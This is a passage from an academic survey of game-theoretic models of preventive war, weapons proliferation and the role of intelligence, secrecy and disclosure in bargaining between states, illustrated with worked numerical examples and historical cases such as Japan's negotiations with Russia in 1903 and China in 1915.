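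Patience does not reliably help, because a patient target cares more about the permanent gain from arming and therefore asks for more. As δ approaches 1, a deal of this kind fails whenever (1 − s)[w<sub>T</sub>(1) − w<sub>T</sub>(0)] exceeds C/(N + 1). But Debs and Monteiro considered only deals in which the deterrer makes the same offer every period, so a more elaborate agreement might keep the peace in some cases where theirs fails.

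Spaniel (2019) is more hopeful about buying off a weapons program. In Spaniel's model, which also has no end date and lets the rising state choose whether to bear the cost of arming, the rising state doesn't build if the threat of preventive war is believable or the cost of building is high enough. When neither condition holds, the declining state immediately offers concessions that match the value of the program, and the rising state accepts them. In both models, threats and concessions can each prevent arming. Debs and Monteiro show how concessions can break down when the declining state can't see whether the rising state is arming anyway and could fight an effective war instead of making them.

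### Programs that advance in stages

Weapons programs take years, and a watching government may care more about how close a program is to success than about whether it exists. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Bas and Coe model a nuclear program with two stages. The program may advance in any period, and the observer does not always learn which stage it has reached. If the states have not made a deal, the observer tolerates a first-stage program but attacks if it learns that the program is in the second stage.

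If no intelligence arrives, the observer has to estimate how far the program has gone. Suppose that in each period a first-stage program has a 20% chance of reaching the second stage, and a second-stage program has a 10% chance of producing a weapon. After one period without news or a weapon, the observer should put the chance that the program has reached the second stage at 18%. That estimate should rise to 59% after five such periods and 80% after ten. At some point the observer may decide that waiting is too risky and attack without new evidence.

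New evidence that the program is still in its first stage resets this estimate to zero. Better monitoring therefore makes the observer more willing to wait and generally reduces mistaken wars. Bas and Coe use "mistaken" differently from Debs and Monteiro. In Bas and Coe's model, the state under attack is always arming, and the observer's mistake is to overestimate its progress.

Better monitoring can make war more likely overall, because the observer catches more programs in their second stage. It can also make war less likely if monitoring is poor and the observer is quick to attack. In that case, an improvement may mostly reveal that programs are still in their first stage. The observer then waits longer, and some programs that it would otherwise have destroyed succeed. Bas and Coe conclude that efforts to improve monitoring may encourage proliferation.

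In Debs and Monteiro's model, by contrast, better detection never raises the probability of war. The difference comes mainly from how early in a program the watching state is willing to attack. A state that attacks at the first sign of a program can discourage its rival from starting one. A state that waits until the program is nearly finished cannot deter its rival in the same way, because the rival can hope to get through the dangerous stage quickly. Better intelligence is thus more likely to keep the peace when the rival believes that starting a program, and not just nearly finishing one, would bring an attack.

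### What the model leaves out

The theorem about perfect information depends on a preventive attack always destroying the program. Suppose instead that an attack in the two-period example succeeds only 70% of the time, and that the deterrer can see everything. If the target arms, the deterrer still attacks, since a 70% chance of saving 0.5 is worth 0.35, more than the 0.2 it loses by going to war. But the target has a 30% chance of keeping arms worth 0.5, which is worth 0.15, more than the 0.1 it invests. So the target arms and war follows, even though neither side has a secret.

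With these numbers, the same thing happens at any success rate between about 60% and 80%, even if the deterrer could keep all of the first prize by holding back. Above 80%, the target gives up arming, and at low enough rates the deterrer doesn't attack. So perfect information about an endogenous shift guarantees peace only if the deterrer can reliably stop the shift. In 2013, Debs and Monteiro doubted that a limited strike would end Iran's nuclear program, parts of which were deep underground, and thought the program might intensify afterward.

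The model also leaves out the program's location. In the model, the deterrer can attack a target that has disclosed nothing and still destroy whatever the target was building. This is reasonable for an invasion that replaces the target's government, but a deterrer relying on airstrikes may be unable to bomb a program it cannot find, however suspicious it is. Poor information can therefore prevent a limited strike as well as provoke one, and a disclosure that proves a program exists may also show where to aim.

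The game also has no false alarms. A positive signal always means that the target is arming, so mistaken wars start only when there is no signal. Real intelligence agencies misread photographs and believe unreliable informants. If a false alarm could also lead to an attack, staying unarmed would be less safe, so the threat of attack would deter arming less well.

Writing about Iraq, Lake asked why an innocent target facing a probable attack would not do everything it could to prove its innocence. Lake's explanation was that Saddam Hussein also wanted to deter Iran and enemies at home. Neither appears in a two-player model, but the target in the model has another reason not to prove its innocence, which is that the deterrer makes all the offers and never gives it more than it could get by fighting. In the two-period example, the target's average payoff is therefore 0.2 at every level of detection,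 while the deterrer gains 0.2 when detection crosses the threshold. The target would have no reason to admit inspectors unless the deterrer shared that gain. This conclusion is too strong for a leader who expects to lose office or be killed in a war, but it suggests why a state might want something in return for transparency.

Lake also pointed out that the deterrer has to estimate the cost and effectiveness of a war correctly, and argued that the American government got both badly wrong in Iraq. In the two-period example, such an error could lead to war. A deterrer that correctly put the cost of war at 0.5 or more would never attack, but one that mistakenly put it at 0.2 could attack on a 40% suspicion.

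Finally, only the target can arm. The deterrer's strength is fixed and known to the target. If the deterrer could also build weapons in secret, the target would have to worry about an attack from a rival stronger than it looked, and might want to arm for protection.

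## What happens when both sides can hide their arming?

Two states that can each arm in secret will sometimes go to war even if both start with the same information. In Debs and Monteiro's model, only one side can arm, so the other's strength is never in doubt. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori 2008), both states invest in their militaries and then bargain. If bargaining fails, they fight, and what each gets from the war depends on how much both have armed.

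### Why predictable arming can't last

Suppose each state could predict exactly how much the other would arm, and those levels kept the peace. Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, explain why this can't last when neither state can see the other's arms. Either state could save money by not arming, and the peace would still hold because its rival wouldn't notice. But if neither state armed, one could arm secretly and start a war it would probably win.

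A simple game shows how hidden arming leads to war. Two states want a prize worth 1. Each secretly decides whether to buy weapons for 0.08, and then they either split the prize evenly or fight over it. If both or neither have armed, each has a 0.5 chance of winning a war. If only one has armed, it has a 0.9 chance. War lowers each side's payoff by 0.1.

If neither state armed, one could secretly arm, attack and expect 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.08 = 0.72 instead of 0.5. If both always armed and kept the peace, each would get 0.42, and either could get 0.5 by secretly not arming. Leaving aside the case in which each state attacks only because it is sure the other will, two identical states arm 80% of the time and attack a quarter of the time when armed. War breaks out 36% of the time, and each state's average payoff is 0.40.

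If the two states could see each other's weapons, both would arm, because an unarmed state would face an attack. Neither would start a war against an equally armed rival, so each would get a payoff of 0.42. Secrecy therefore leaves both slightly worse off and adds a large risk of war.

Meirowitz and Sartori show that states can create an information problem through their own choices about arms. They argue that this explains why governments spend so much on military secrecy and why they often disagree about which side is stronger. Fearon doubted that leaders often have military secrets. This result suggests a motive for keeping them, but it isn't evidence that leaders succeed.

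In the example, war also depends on states being unable to prove what weapons they have. An armed state would gain by showing its weapons, because no rival would attack a state it knew was armed. It would hide them only if showing them were impossible or harmful, as it would have been for Japan in 1904.

### When each state can see the other's weapons

In Jackson and Morelli's model, each state sees the other's arms before deciding whether to fight, and war can still happen. Each period, both states choose their arms at the same time, giving up consumption to pay for them. Either can then start a war, which ends the game and gives the winner part of the loser's future resources. In the basic version, the states can't make binding agreements.

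The outcome depends on the cost of war. In one example, the winner takes half of the loser's future resources, a state's chance of winning equals its share of all the arms, and both states care half as much about each period as about the one before it. If war costs each state at least half of one period's resources, they can live in peace without arming. If it costs an eighth or less, war can be certain, because both would rather fight now than keep spending to match each other's arms. Between these levels, the probability of war in any period is always above zero and below one.

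In this middle range, matching arms can't keep the peace permanently. A state that disarmed completely would invite an attack because its rival would notice. But if both states strictly prefer peace to a war between equals, either can cut its arms slightly without provoking an attack. Both have a reason to make such cuts, and if both became weak, either could gain by arming heavily and attacking.

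States therefore vary how much they arm. Jackson and Morelli call lightly armed states doves and heavily armed ones hawks, and show that some states must also choose a middle level that deters hawks but isn't worth having against weaker rivals. Suppose there were only doves and hawks. Arming heavily would turn peace with a dove into a war that the state would probably win. It would also turn a war with a hawk, which the state would probably lose, into peace, and save the cost of fighting. If heavy arming were worthwhile against doves, it would be even more worthwhile against hawks, so every state would arm heavily and there would be no doves.

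Jackson and Morelli work out some surprising effects of this in a version with three levels of arms. If hawks become more likely to beat doves, war becomes less common because more states choose the middle level. If states have some chance of reaching a binding settlement after they arm, there are fewer wars but more hawks, and a failure to settle is more likely to lead to war.

Jackson and Morelli found a similar pattern in data from 1816 to 2000. Disputes per country increased, the relative size of countries' militaries varied more, and wars per country declined. But the decline in wars was only weakly significant, and negotiated settlements also became less common, which fits poorly with the explanation that wars declined because settlement became more likely.

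Whether states go to war depends heavily on when they decide how much to arm. In an earlier model by Powell, states take turns adjusting their arms, so each can respond to the other, and they reach a lasting stalemate without war. Jackson and Morelli conclude that war is inevitable if part of one state's arming is still undecided when the other responds. Their model also resets arms to zero each period. They suspect that the risk of war would remain if states could build up gradually, but they do not prove this.

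When a hawk attacks a dove in this model, both know exactly how strong the other is, and they fight because of a commitment problem. In Meirowitz and Sartori's models, the states can bargain, but uncertainty about each other's strength can make the bargaining fail. Making arms visible is therefore not enough to prevent war unless states can also make binding agreements.

### A spy who is sometimes wrong

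Governments usually have some intelligence on a rival's weapons program, but part of it is false. *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) studies an observer whose spy reports either "bomb" or "no bomb". The spy is right more than half the time but not always, and both sides know how often.

The target first decides whether to build a bomb. If it doesn't build one, it can prove this by opening its facilities. Some governments would rather be attacked than open up, because openness would make them look weak at home or to other enemies. The observer doesn't know whether it faces such a government. If the target stays closed, the observer reads the spy's report and decides whether to attack. It wants to attack only if the target has built a bomb.

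Consider a target that will never open its facilities, with payoffs that fit this description:

| | Observer attacks | Observer does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Target builds | Target 0, observer 0.6 | Target 1, observer 0 |
| Target does not build | Target 0.1, observer 0.4 | Target 0.3, observer 1 |

The observer attacks if it thinks a bomb is more likely than not. In equilibrium, the accuracy of the spy has a large effect on both sides:

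| | Spy is right 60% of the time | Spy is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Target builds | 60% | 10% |
| Observer attacks after a "bomb" report | 100% | 80% |
| Observer attacks after a "no bomb" report | 64% | 0% |
| Overall chance of an attack | 83% | 14% |
| Share of attacks that hit an innocent target | 38% | 50% |

Oddly, the observer is less willing to act on a "bomb" report from the better spy. In 100 plays with this spy, the target builds in only 10, and the spy catches 9 of them. But the spy also wrongly reports a bomb in 9 of the 90 plays in which the target does not build, so a "bomb" report is right only half the time. With the worse spy, the target builds in 60 of 100 plays. The spy reports "no bomb" in 24 of those 60 and in 24 of the other 40, so a "no bomb" report is also right only half the time.

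The observer may therefore attack an innocent target even when the spy correctly reports that there is no bomb. With the worse spy, this happens in 15% of plays. Replacing the worse spy with the better one helps both sides in this example, raising the observer's average payoff from 0.52 to 0.90 and the target's from 0.14 to 0.28.

A target may also try to disrupt the spying. *Attacking a Nuclear Facility with a Noisy Intelligence and Signal Disruption* (Biran, Ma and Tauman, 2019) models a target that, if it builds a bomb, can use technology that sometimes makes the spy's report worthless. Better disruption technology lowers the target's payoff, because the observer knows about it and becomes more willing to attack. The target would be better off if it could commit to not using the technology. Because refusing inspections is now more dangerous, the target is also more likely to accept them.

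### When ambiguity protects a weak state

Doubt about whether a state is arming is dangerous for an innocent target if the observer wants to destroy weapons, but it can protect a weak state if the observer attacks only states that can't defend themselves. Baliga and Sjöström (2008) analyze the second case in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*.

In their model, a small power decides whether to invest in advanced weapons. The investment may fail, and only the small power learns whether it has. It can then admit inspectors, who never make mistakes, or refuse. Finally, a big power decides whether to attack. The big power may be a dove, which never attacks; a hawk, which always attacks; or an opportunist, which attacks an unarmed small power but usually leaves an armed one alone. These labels describe what the big power wants, not how heavily it has armed.

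If others can always find out whether a small power is armed, every opportunist will attack it when it is unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström show that the small power then always invests in weapons, unless they are very expensive relative to their benefits. Uncertainty about whether it is armed deters some opportunists, so it has less need for real weapons.

Showing its weapons can be risky for an armed small power, because the big power also worries that it is facing a "crazy" government, one that might share weapons with terrorists, and inspectors can't rule this out. In the equilibrium with full ambiguity, the big power would take a sudden display of weapons as a sign of such a government and be more likely to attack.

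Whether the big power benefits from ambiguity depends on the cost of weapons relative to their chance of success and their value in a war. If this cost is very high, the small power won't arm even under inspection, so the big power gains nothing by allowing ambiguity. If it is very low, the small power is likely to arm either way, and at least some opportunists would prefer inspections because they could then learn when the investment had failed. At intermediate costs, ambiguity reduces arming so much that every type of big power prefers it.

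The small power may not benefit from ambiguity. When it is unarmed, ambiguity protects it from the less aggressive opportunists. But when it is armed, the more aggressive ones may attack by mistake because they can't see the weapons that would have deterred them. If these mistakes are common enough, ambiguity helps the big power at the small power's expense.

This disagreement among types of big power gives diplomacy a role. In some cases, opportunists demand inspections even though this makes the small power more likely to arm. Doves and hawks both send a conciliatory message, because neither would use the information and both want the small power to stay unarmed. The message works only if the small power thinks the sender is unlikely to be a hawk.

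Jelnov and colleagues' observer wants to attack only if there is a bomb, while Baliga and Sjöström's opportunist wants to attack only if there are no weapons. A real program may move from one situation to the other, provoking an attack while it is unfinished and deterring one once it has succeeded, so the observer has to estimate how close it is to success.

### Guessing how close a program is to success

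*Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) studies two states: an observer, which already has a new weapon, and a builder, which is trying to acquire it. Both states know that the builder is trying, but not when it will succeed. In each period, they bargain over a prize, and the observer can attack. If it doesn't, the builder acquires the weapon with probability λ.

Let p<sub>1</sub> be the observer's chance of winning a war while it alone has the weapon, and p<sub>2</sub> its chance once both have it. The costs of war are c<sub>O</sub> for the observer and c<sub>B</sub> for the builder in every period, and δ is again the weight on the next period. The observer attacks if

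λ × δ/(1 − δ) × [(p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>) − (c<sub>O</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>)] > 1 − (p<sub>1</sub> − c<sub>O</sub>).

The right side is what the observer gains by waiting one more period if the builder gives it the whole prize. The left side is what the observer expects to lose if the builder succeeds in the meantime. If the builder's success would cut the observer's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.4, war costs each side 0.1, and δ is 0.9, the observer attacks once it thinks the builder has more than about a 17% chance of succeeding in the next period.

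That chance usually grows as a program advances. If it is 2% in the first year and 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% in the next four, the observer waits four years and attacks at the start of the fifth. By then, there is a 29% chance that the builder has already succeeded. An observer willing to fight for its monopoly can therefore still lose it, because postponing a costly war seemed worth the risk.

Better surveillance helps the observer here and hurts the builder. An observer that could see everything would wait until the builder was about to succeed and then attack, so the builder would suffer a war and never get the weapon. An observer that could see nothing would never attack if the weapon was so hard to build that the observer's estimate never rose above 17%.

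A builder's announcement that its progress is slow would be no more believable than a claim to be strong. But inspections could prove that progress was slow, and the builder might have to accept them to avoid an attack. A builder close to success would want to keep inspectors out. An observer that understood this would presumably treat a sudden end to inspections as a warning.

War can also begin before either state has the weapon, when both may acquire it and either may do so first. A state that expects to fall behind has less reason to wait if it also thinks war will follow anyway once one of them has the weapon. Bas and Coe argue that uncertainty about future technology makes early war less likely, because neither side can be sure which of them the technology will favor.

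The main limitation of this model is that the builder can't choose to stop. Bas and Coe's 2016 model, described earlier, lets the builder decide whether to invest. Coe's *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (2012), which contains what appears to be an early version of that work, also finds that a state may turn down a deal to give up its program because progress could bring a better offer. Some states may therefore invest in a weapon partly to get a better deal for giving it up.

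### Who gains from better information?

In all of these models, a state can have good reasons to keep its rival uncertain, even when this creates a risk of war. The models also show why greater openness does not guarantee peace. Jackson and Morelli's hawks attack doves whose weakness they can see, and Baliga and Sjöström's opportunists attack a small power when they learn that its investment has failed. Bas and Coe's observer uses better information to choose the best moment to strike.

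Perfect detection brings peace in Debs and Monteiro's model because the target can keep itself safe by not arming. In Jelnov and colleagues' model, an innocent target that opens its facilities is also safe, so better intelligence can help both sides. In Bas and Coe's model, however, the builder cannot stop its program, so better intelligence helps the observer but harms the builder.

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the small power can choose not to arm, but proving that it hasn't armed exposes it to attack. It would have less reason to arm if the big power could commit to not attacking a state that passed an inspection. The big power can't credibly promise this, so inspections that fully reveal what the small power has can still push it to arm.

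## When does learning about a coming power shift make war more likely?

A declining state that doesn't know how strong its rival will become may keep the peace, then attack once it finds out. Powell describes such wars as combining an information problem, in which the state is unsure what kind of rival it faces, with a commitment problem, in which it would fight some possible rivals even if it knew everything about them. If it faces one of those rivals, more evidence makes war more likely, as it did for Britain in 1939.

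Most models of war as an information problem rule out, by assumption, a government that learns what its rival wants and decides it would rather fight. They start from a game in which fully informed states never fight, and then add uncertainty. Powell points out that in such a game, a satisfied state that knows what its rival wants always prefers to buy the rival off, however large the concession, because peace saves the cost of a war and the satisfied state keeps the saving.

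### An uncertain forecast

The two-period example can show both problems at once if neither state knows how strong the rising state will become. The rising state's chance of winning a war is still 0.2 today, but in the next period it will be 0.9 with probability q and 0.4 otherwise. Both states will learn the true figure before they bargain again.

As before, attacking today is worth 1.5 to the declining state, while peace is worth 1.2 if the rival reaches 0.9 and 1.7 if it reaches only 0.4. If q, the probability that the rival reaches 0.9, is 0.3, peace is worth 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.7 × 1.7 = 1.55 on average, so the declining state waits. It would attack if it knew the rival would reach 0.9, but it thinks the rival probably won't.

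Now suppose both states receive a perfectly reliable forecast before they decide. In 70% of cases, the forecast is 0.4 and the states stay at peace. In the other 30%, it is 0.9 and the declining state attacks. The forecast raises the chance of war from zero to 30% without changing either state's strength.

If q is 0.6, peace is worth only 1.4 on average, so a declining state without a forecast is certain to attack. The same forecast now prevents war whenever the rival is growing slowly, which cuts the chance of war to 60%.

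| | Chance of war | Declining state's average payoff | Rising state's average payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.3, no forecast | 0% | 1.55 | 0.45 | 2.00 |
| q = 0.3, forecast | 30% | 1.64 | 0.30 | 1.94 |
| q = 0.6, no forecast | 100% | 1.50 | 0.30 | 1.80 |
| q = 0.6, forecast | 60% | 1.58 | 0.30 | 1.88 |

### What the declining state already feared

The effect of the forecast reverses at q = 0.4, where the declining state expects its rival's later chance of winning to be 0.6 on average. This is also the threshold for war when both states know the future. The two match because each extra 0.1 in that chance hurts the declining state by the same amount, so only the average matters to it.

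In this example, a declining state whose average forecast is below the threshold will keep the peace if it learns nothing new, so the only change accurate news can make is to cause a war. If its average forecast is above the threshold, it will fight unless accurate news changes its mind. The same report could therefore make one government more likely to fight and another less likely, depending on what each expected beforehand. If every future that a state considers possible is on the same side of the threshold, the news makes no difference to whether it fights.

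Partial news changes the outcome only if it moves the average across the threshold. Evidence that raises q from 0.3 to 0.38 preserves peace, but a further small rise to 0.42 leads to war. A long run of harmless disclosures is therefore weak evidence that the next one will be harmless.

Whether a forecast helps can also depend on the cost of war. If war cost each side 0.2 instead of 0.1, the threshold would be 0.8. At q = 0.6, the declining state's average forecast is 0.7, so it would keep the peace without further news. Full disclosure would bring war 60% of the time. The same disclosure that reduces the risk of war at a cost of 0.1 would therefore increase it at a cost of 0.2. Once the cost to each side exceeds 0.25, the declining state would tolerate even a rival that was sure to reach 0.9, and disclosure would carry no risk of war.

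When the declining state is already frightened, a partial forecast can prevent more wars than a complete one. Take 100 plays of the original game at q = 0.6, where the rival is heading for 0.9 in 60 of them. Suppose a forecaster raises the alarm in only 34 of those 60 and otherwise stays silent, and both states know this. Of the 66 plays without an alarm, 26 involve a fast-growing rival, or 39%, which is just low enough for the declining state to wait. War now happens in 34 plays, instead of the 60 under a complete forecast. But because the declining state sometimes leaves a dangerous rival alone, its average payoff is barely above the 1.5 it could get by attacking at once. It would prefer the complete forecast and would have good reason to press for it.

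### Who gains from the forecast

At q = 0.3, the forecast raises the declining state's average payoff by 0.09 and lowers the rising state's by 0.15. The difference of 0.06 is the average damage from the wars the forecast causes. Whenever the rising state is heading for 0.9, war leaves the declining state 0.3 better off than peace would have and the rising state 0.5 worse off.

In this example, a forecast can't leave the declining state worse off, since the state could always ignore it and act as before. A government may therefore be acting sensibly when it spends money to find out how fast a rival is growing, even if what it learns makes the two countries worse off overall.

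The rising state would pay the declining state as much as 0.15 to remain ignorant, and the declining state would accept anything above 0.09. But they can't make this deal, because the rising state has nothing left to offer today and the declining state couldn't credibly promise not to look.

All of this assumes that the rising state can't change course. If it could limit its own strength, as in Chadefaux's model, or had not yet decided to arm, as in Debs and Monteiro's, it might respond to a forecast of 0.9 by holding back. The danger is greatest when a disclosure comes too late for the rising state to slow down, or when that state can't show that it has slowed down.

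### Estimating a shift that has not happened yet

Standard models of preventive war assume that both states know how power will change. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, Bas and Schub (2017) drop this assumption. The states in their model estimate future shifts from their own and their rivals' past and present capabilities, and revise these estimates as capabilities change. Commitment problems can still cause war, but less often than the standard models predict. Bas and Schub especially doubt that a state will attack because an unexpected event has suddenly given it an advantage.

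The two-period example suggests why. Suppose an unexpected event has just raised a state's chance of winning to 0.8. If the state knew that its chance would fall to 0.1 in the next period, it would attack, because its rival's chance would rise to 0.9. But suppose neither state knows whether the change is temporary, and both think the advantage is equally likely to disappear or to last. The rival's later chance of winning is then 0.55 on average, which is below the 0.6 threshold for attacking. Peace is worth 1.55 to the favored state and war is worth 1.5, so it waits.

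Bas and Schub also report statistical support for their model. If they are right, peace after large changes in power sometimes depends on governments not knowing how long the changes will last, and better forecasting would remove part of that protection. In the example, learning that the advantage was temporary would bring war, while learning that it was permanent would not.

The example assumes that leaders are neutral about risk. Bas and Schub (2016), in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, argue that states tend to be more cautious when they are less sure how a war would turn out. Such caution would make a declining state slower to attack, but it might still attack, because living beside a rival of unknown future strength is also risky.

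Leaders can also be surer than their evidence allows. Schub, in *Are You Certain?*, argues that certainty about an opponent's military promotes peace when the evidence justifies it, but can make war more likely when it doesn't. Schub expects unjustified certainty to be most common when leaders have no combat experience, or when the officials who run diplomacy don't help make the estimates. In the example, suppose the evidence supports only a 30% chance that the rival will reach 0.9, but advisers tell the leader that it is certain. The state attacks, even though there is a 70% chance that the rival would have reached only 0.4. An accurate forecast would have led to war in only 30% of cases.

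### What states learn by fighting

If war results from disagreement about relative strength, it should end once the opponents have learned enough about each other. *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev 2003) models such a war, where the two sides learn from battles and from each other's offers. Each side chooses its own offers and can use them to mislead, but neither can fake the result of a battle.

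Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba (2011), in *Information, Commitment, and War*, combine uncertainty and shifting power in one model and find that learning through fighting can prolong a war rather than shorten it. In their model, a settlement can become less likely the longer the war lasts, and a side's war aims grow as it becomes more confident that its opponent will be unacceptably strong in the future.

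Suppose the declining state in the two-period example has gone to war at q = 0.6, and its rival then fights better than expected. If the fighting revealed only present strength, the declining state would lower its demands and the war might end. But if the fighting also suggested that the rival had more room to grow, q might rise to 0.8. The best peace would then be worth 1.3 instead of 1.4, and a settlement that left the rival's army and factories intact would look worse than it did before the war.

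Powell also argues that ignorance may explain why a civil war starts but is a poor explanation for why it is still going ten years later. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Fearon, whom Powell quotes, judged that the two sides in an insurgency usually understand each other's capabilities and determination after a few years of fighting. The length of these wars doesn't prove that a commitment problem keeps them going, however, since other things might do so.

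Learning can raise the risk of war even when power isn't shifting, but only while the learning is incomplete. *Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) models a state that makes a single demand without knowing its chance of winning, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Its rival knows the true figure. If each side would lose 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting, the state demands 0.9 of the prize, and war follows 80% of the time.

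Now suppose the state first fights a small skirmish, which it wins with the same probability as it would win the war.

| Result of the skirmish | State's demand | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| No skirmish | 0.90 | 80% |
| Win | 0.92 | 67% |
| Loss | 0.70 | 84% |

After a loss, the state demands much less, but its rival is more likely to be strong and refuses more often. A skirmish lowers the risk of war to 76% on average, but half the time it leaves the risk higher than before. Fey shows that a long series of such signals can also leave the risk higher. The effect disappears as the state approaches full knowledge. In the two-period example, however, full knowledge makes war certain when the rival is heading for 0.9.

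### When only one side learns

Both states learn the same thing from a public forecast, but governments also learn in private, through secret exercises, weapons tests and proxy conflicts. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models a state that can spend resources to find out its own strength before it receives an offer. Its rival doesn't know whether it has done so.

In the earlier example of states A and B, war is possible only when B knows its own strength and A doesn't. B had a 0.2 chance of winning if weak and 0.6 if strong, and the two were equally likely. If neither state knows B's strength, B expects 0.3 from a war, so A offers 0.3 and B accepts. If B alone learns its strength, and A knows that B has learned it, A goes back to gambling with an offer of 0.1, and the chance of war is one half. If both learn B's strength, there is no war.

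B also has an incentive to learn its own strength. When A offers 0.3, a strong B would do better by refusing and fighting for 0.5, so knowing its strength is worth 0.1 to B on average. Gibilisco and colleagues prove that this incentive arises generally in such bargaining. The offer that barely satisfies an uninformed rival is also the offer that makes learning most valuable to it.

In their model, the risk of war is highest when learning is moderately expensive. If it is very expensive, nobody learns and the peace holds. If it is cheap, the state receiving the offer always learns, and its rival can plan for that. In between, the rival has to guess whether the state has learned. It may offer terms that only a state that knows it is weak would accept, and a state that hasn't learned will refuse them. In the example, B would turn down 0.1 if it didn't know its own strength.

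Gibilisco and colleagues also find that greater uncertainty can sometimes make peace more likely, but only if the uncertainty is large and mostly concerns how costly a war would be for the state that might learn. More uncertainty about relative power leads to more war. This doesn't contradict *Peaceful Uncertainty*, because Bas and Schub write about future power and Gibilisco and colleagues about present power. A state that doesn't know how strong a rival is today will find it harder to choose an offer the rival will accept, but if it doesn't know how strong the rival will become, it may not see that it has a reason to attack.

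### When learning helps the two sides make a deal

Learning about a rival's prospects is much less dangerous if a concession of the right size can still satisfy the rival. Members of the nuclear non-proliferation regime give technical help to countries that are considering building nuclear weapons, although the help would speed up a weapons program. *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* (Spaniel, 2022) explains this help partly as a way for donors to learn how skilled the recipient's nuclear scientists are. The donors can then judge what else they need to offer.

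In Spaniel's model, donors sometimes accept a weaker bargaining position to learn how capable the recipient is. *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* also identifies cases in which the assistance itself leads to proliferation. But a donor that learns the recipient's capability can respond without going to war, an option the declining state in the two-period example lacks when its rival is heading for 0.9.

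The declining state might also learn that its rival wants less than it could take. Suppose it knows that the rival will reach 0.9 but thinks the rival might be modest and content with 0.3 of the second prize. Peace is then worth 1.7 if the rival is modest and 1.2 otherwise, so the declining state will wait if it thinks the rival is at least 60% likely to be modest.

A government will find it hard to judge whether a rival's aims are modest while the rival is weak, because a weak rival has a reason to appear modest whatever it wants. Yoder argues in *Hedging for Better Bets* that a declining state can learn more by containing its rival to a limited degree, short of war, because the rival then has less reason to misrepresent its aims. If that is right, a government that has just learned how fast its rival is growing has a third option besides attacking and doing nothing. But this option helps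 avoid war only if the rival's aims really are modest. A rival that would take most of what is in dispute as soon as it could presents a commitment problem, and learning its aims would confirm the case for war.

### Delay as a clue

A state that expects to become stronger has a reason to prolong negotiations, and its rival may notice. *The Politics of Delay in Crisis Negotiation* (Dong, 2023) models a state that is either rising or static. A rising state can stall until its power has grown. A static state gains nothing by stalling, but accidents can also delay its negotiations. When a delay occurs, the other state must decide whether to attack or wait.

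Dong's numerical example assumes a 45% chance of an accidental delay. If the rising state's payoff from war would grow from 0.35 to 0.75, its rival keeps waiting as long as it thinks there is at most a 50% chance that the other state is rising.

Suppose the rival can't tell stalling from an accidental delay and, before talks begin, sees a 25% chance that the other state is rising. In 100 negotiations, all 25 rising states stall, and accidents delay about 34 of the 75 static states. A delay therefore raises the rival's estimate to 43%. At that estimate the rival waits, so every rising state finishes growing in peace. If the rival starts at 40% instead, a delay raises its estimate to 60% and it attacks, even though many of the states it attacks are static.

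If the rival can see what caused a delay, a rising state no longer stalls, because stalling would expose it and risk an attack. There is then no war at either 25% or 40%, so at 40%, learning the cause of a delay prevents war. But a rising state becomes stronger only if an accident gives it time.

Excuses also become less believable as delay continues. In a longer version of Dong's game, the shift in power takes an uncertain amount of time. Suppose a rising state has a 20% chance of completing its growth in each period, and its rival begins with a 20% suspicion. If no growth appears, the suspicion rises to 31% after one period of delay, 44% after two, and 58% after three. Eventually the rival decides that further delay is too dangerous and attacks.

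Dong applies the model to two negotiations involving Japan. In 1903, Russian diplomats blamed slow replies about Manchuria on bureaucratic procedure, illness in the royal family and the emperor's holiday plans. Japan put up with this for months, then concluded that Russia was using the time to strengthen its forces in the region, and went to war in 1904. In 1915, Japan presented China with 21 demands that would have given Japan control over much of the Chinese government's work. China's foreign minister, Lu Tseng-Tsiang, pleaded ill health and the need to consult the president, and had his staff serve tea and cigarettes at the long meetings. Meanwhile, China disclosed the harshest demands to Britain and looked for foreign support. Japan kept negotiating and had to settle for less.

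Dong argues that Japan was more patient in 1915 because it didn't expect China to become stronger. The European powers were busy with the First World War, and their first reactions to the demands were mild. Both cases fit the model, but they also differ in other ways. For example, China gained diplomatic support, while Russia was adding troops. Two cases are also too few to show how often stalling succeeds.

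### Can a rising state simply stay silent?

At q = 0.3, a state heading for 0.9 would prefer not to reveal its prospects. Silence may not work, though, if slower-growing states can prove that they are growing slowly, because the declining state may then suspect that any state offering no proof is growing quickly.

Suppose that 30 of 100 rising states are fast growers heading for 0.9, the other 70 are slow growers heading for 0.4, and only the slow growers can offer proof. If none do, a silent state has a 30% chance of being a fast grower, and the declining state waits. If 25 slow growers offer proof, 30 of the remaining 75 states are fast growers, and that 40% chance is the highest the declining state will tolerate. If one more offers proof, the declining state attacks every silent rival, so any slow grower that prefers peace has to offer proof too. Only the 30 fast growers then remain silent,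 and war breaks out as often as it would with full disclosure.

A slow grower may have no reason to start this process. At q = 0.3, it can safely stay silent as long as most others do too. At q = 0.6, silence brings an attack, so a slow grower immediately offers proof that it is growing slowly if it prefers peace even slightly to war. Silence is therefore most likely to break down where it already leads to war, and the proof then reduces the risk of war from 100% to 60%. Where silence keeps the peace, it can last, but only if few states have another reason to open up, such as a wish for trade or foreign investment.

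It also depends on how hard the proof is to provide. Lindsey (2015) writes in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* that states have often found easy ways to show what they have. During difficult negotiations in 1887, the German chancellor Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador a copy of Germany's secret treaty with Austria. But it is much harder for a slow grower to prove that it has no hidden program and won't start one soon than it was for Bismarck to prove that a treaty existed. If only a third of the slow growers could prove this, and all of that third did, fast growers would make up 39% of the silent states and the peace would still hold.

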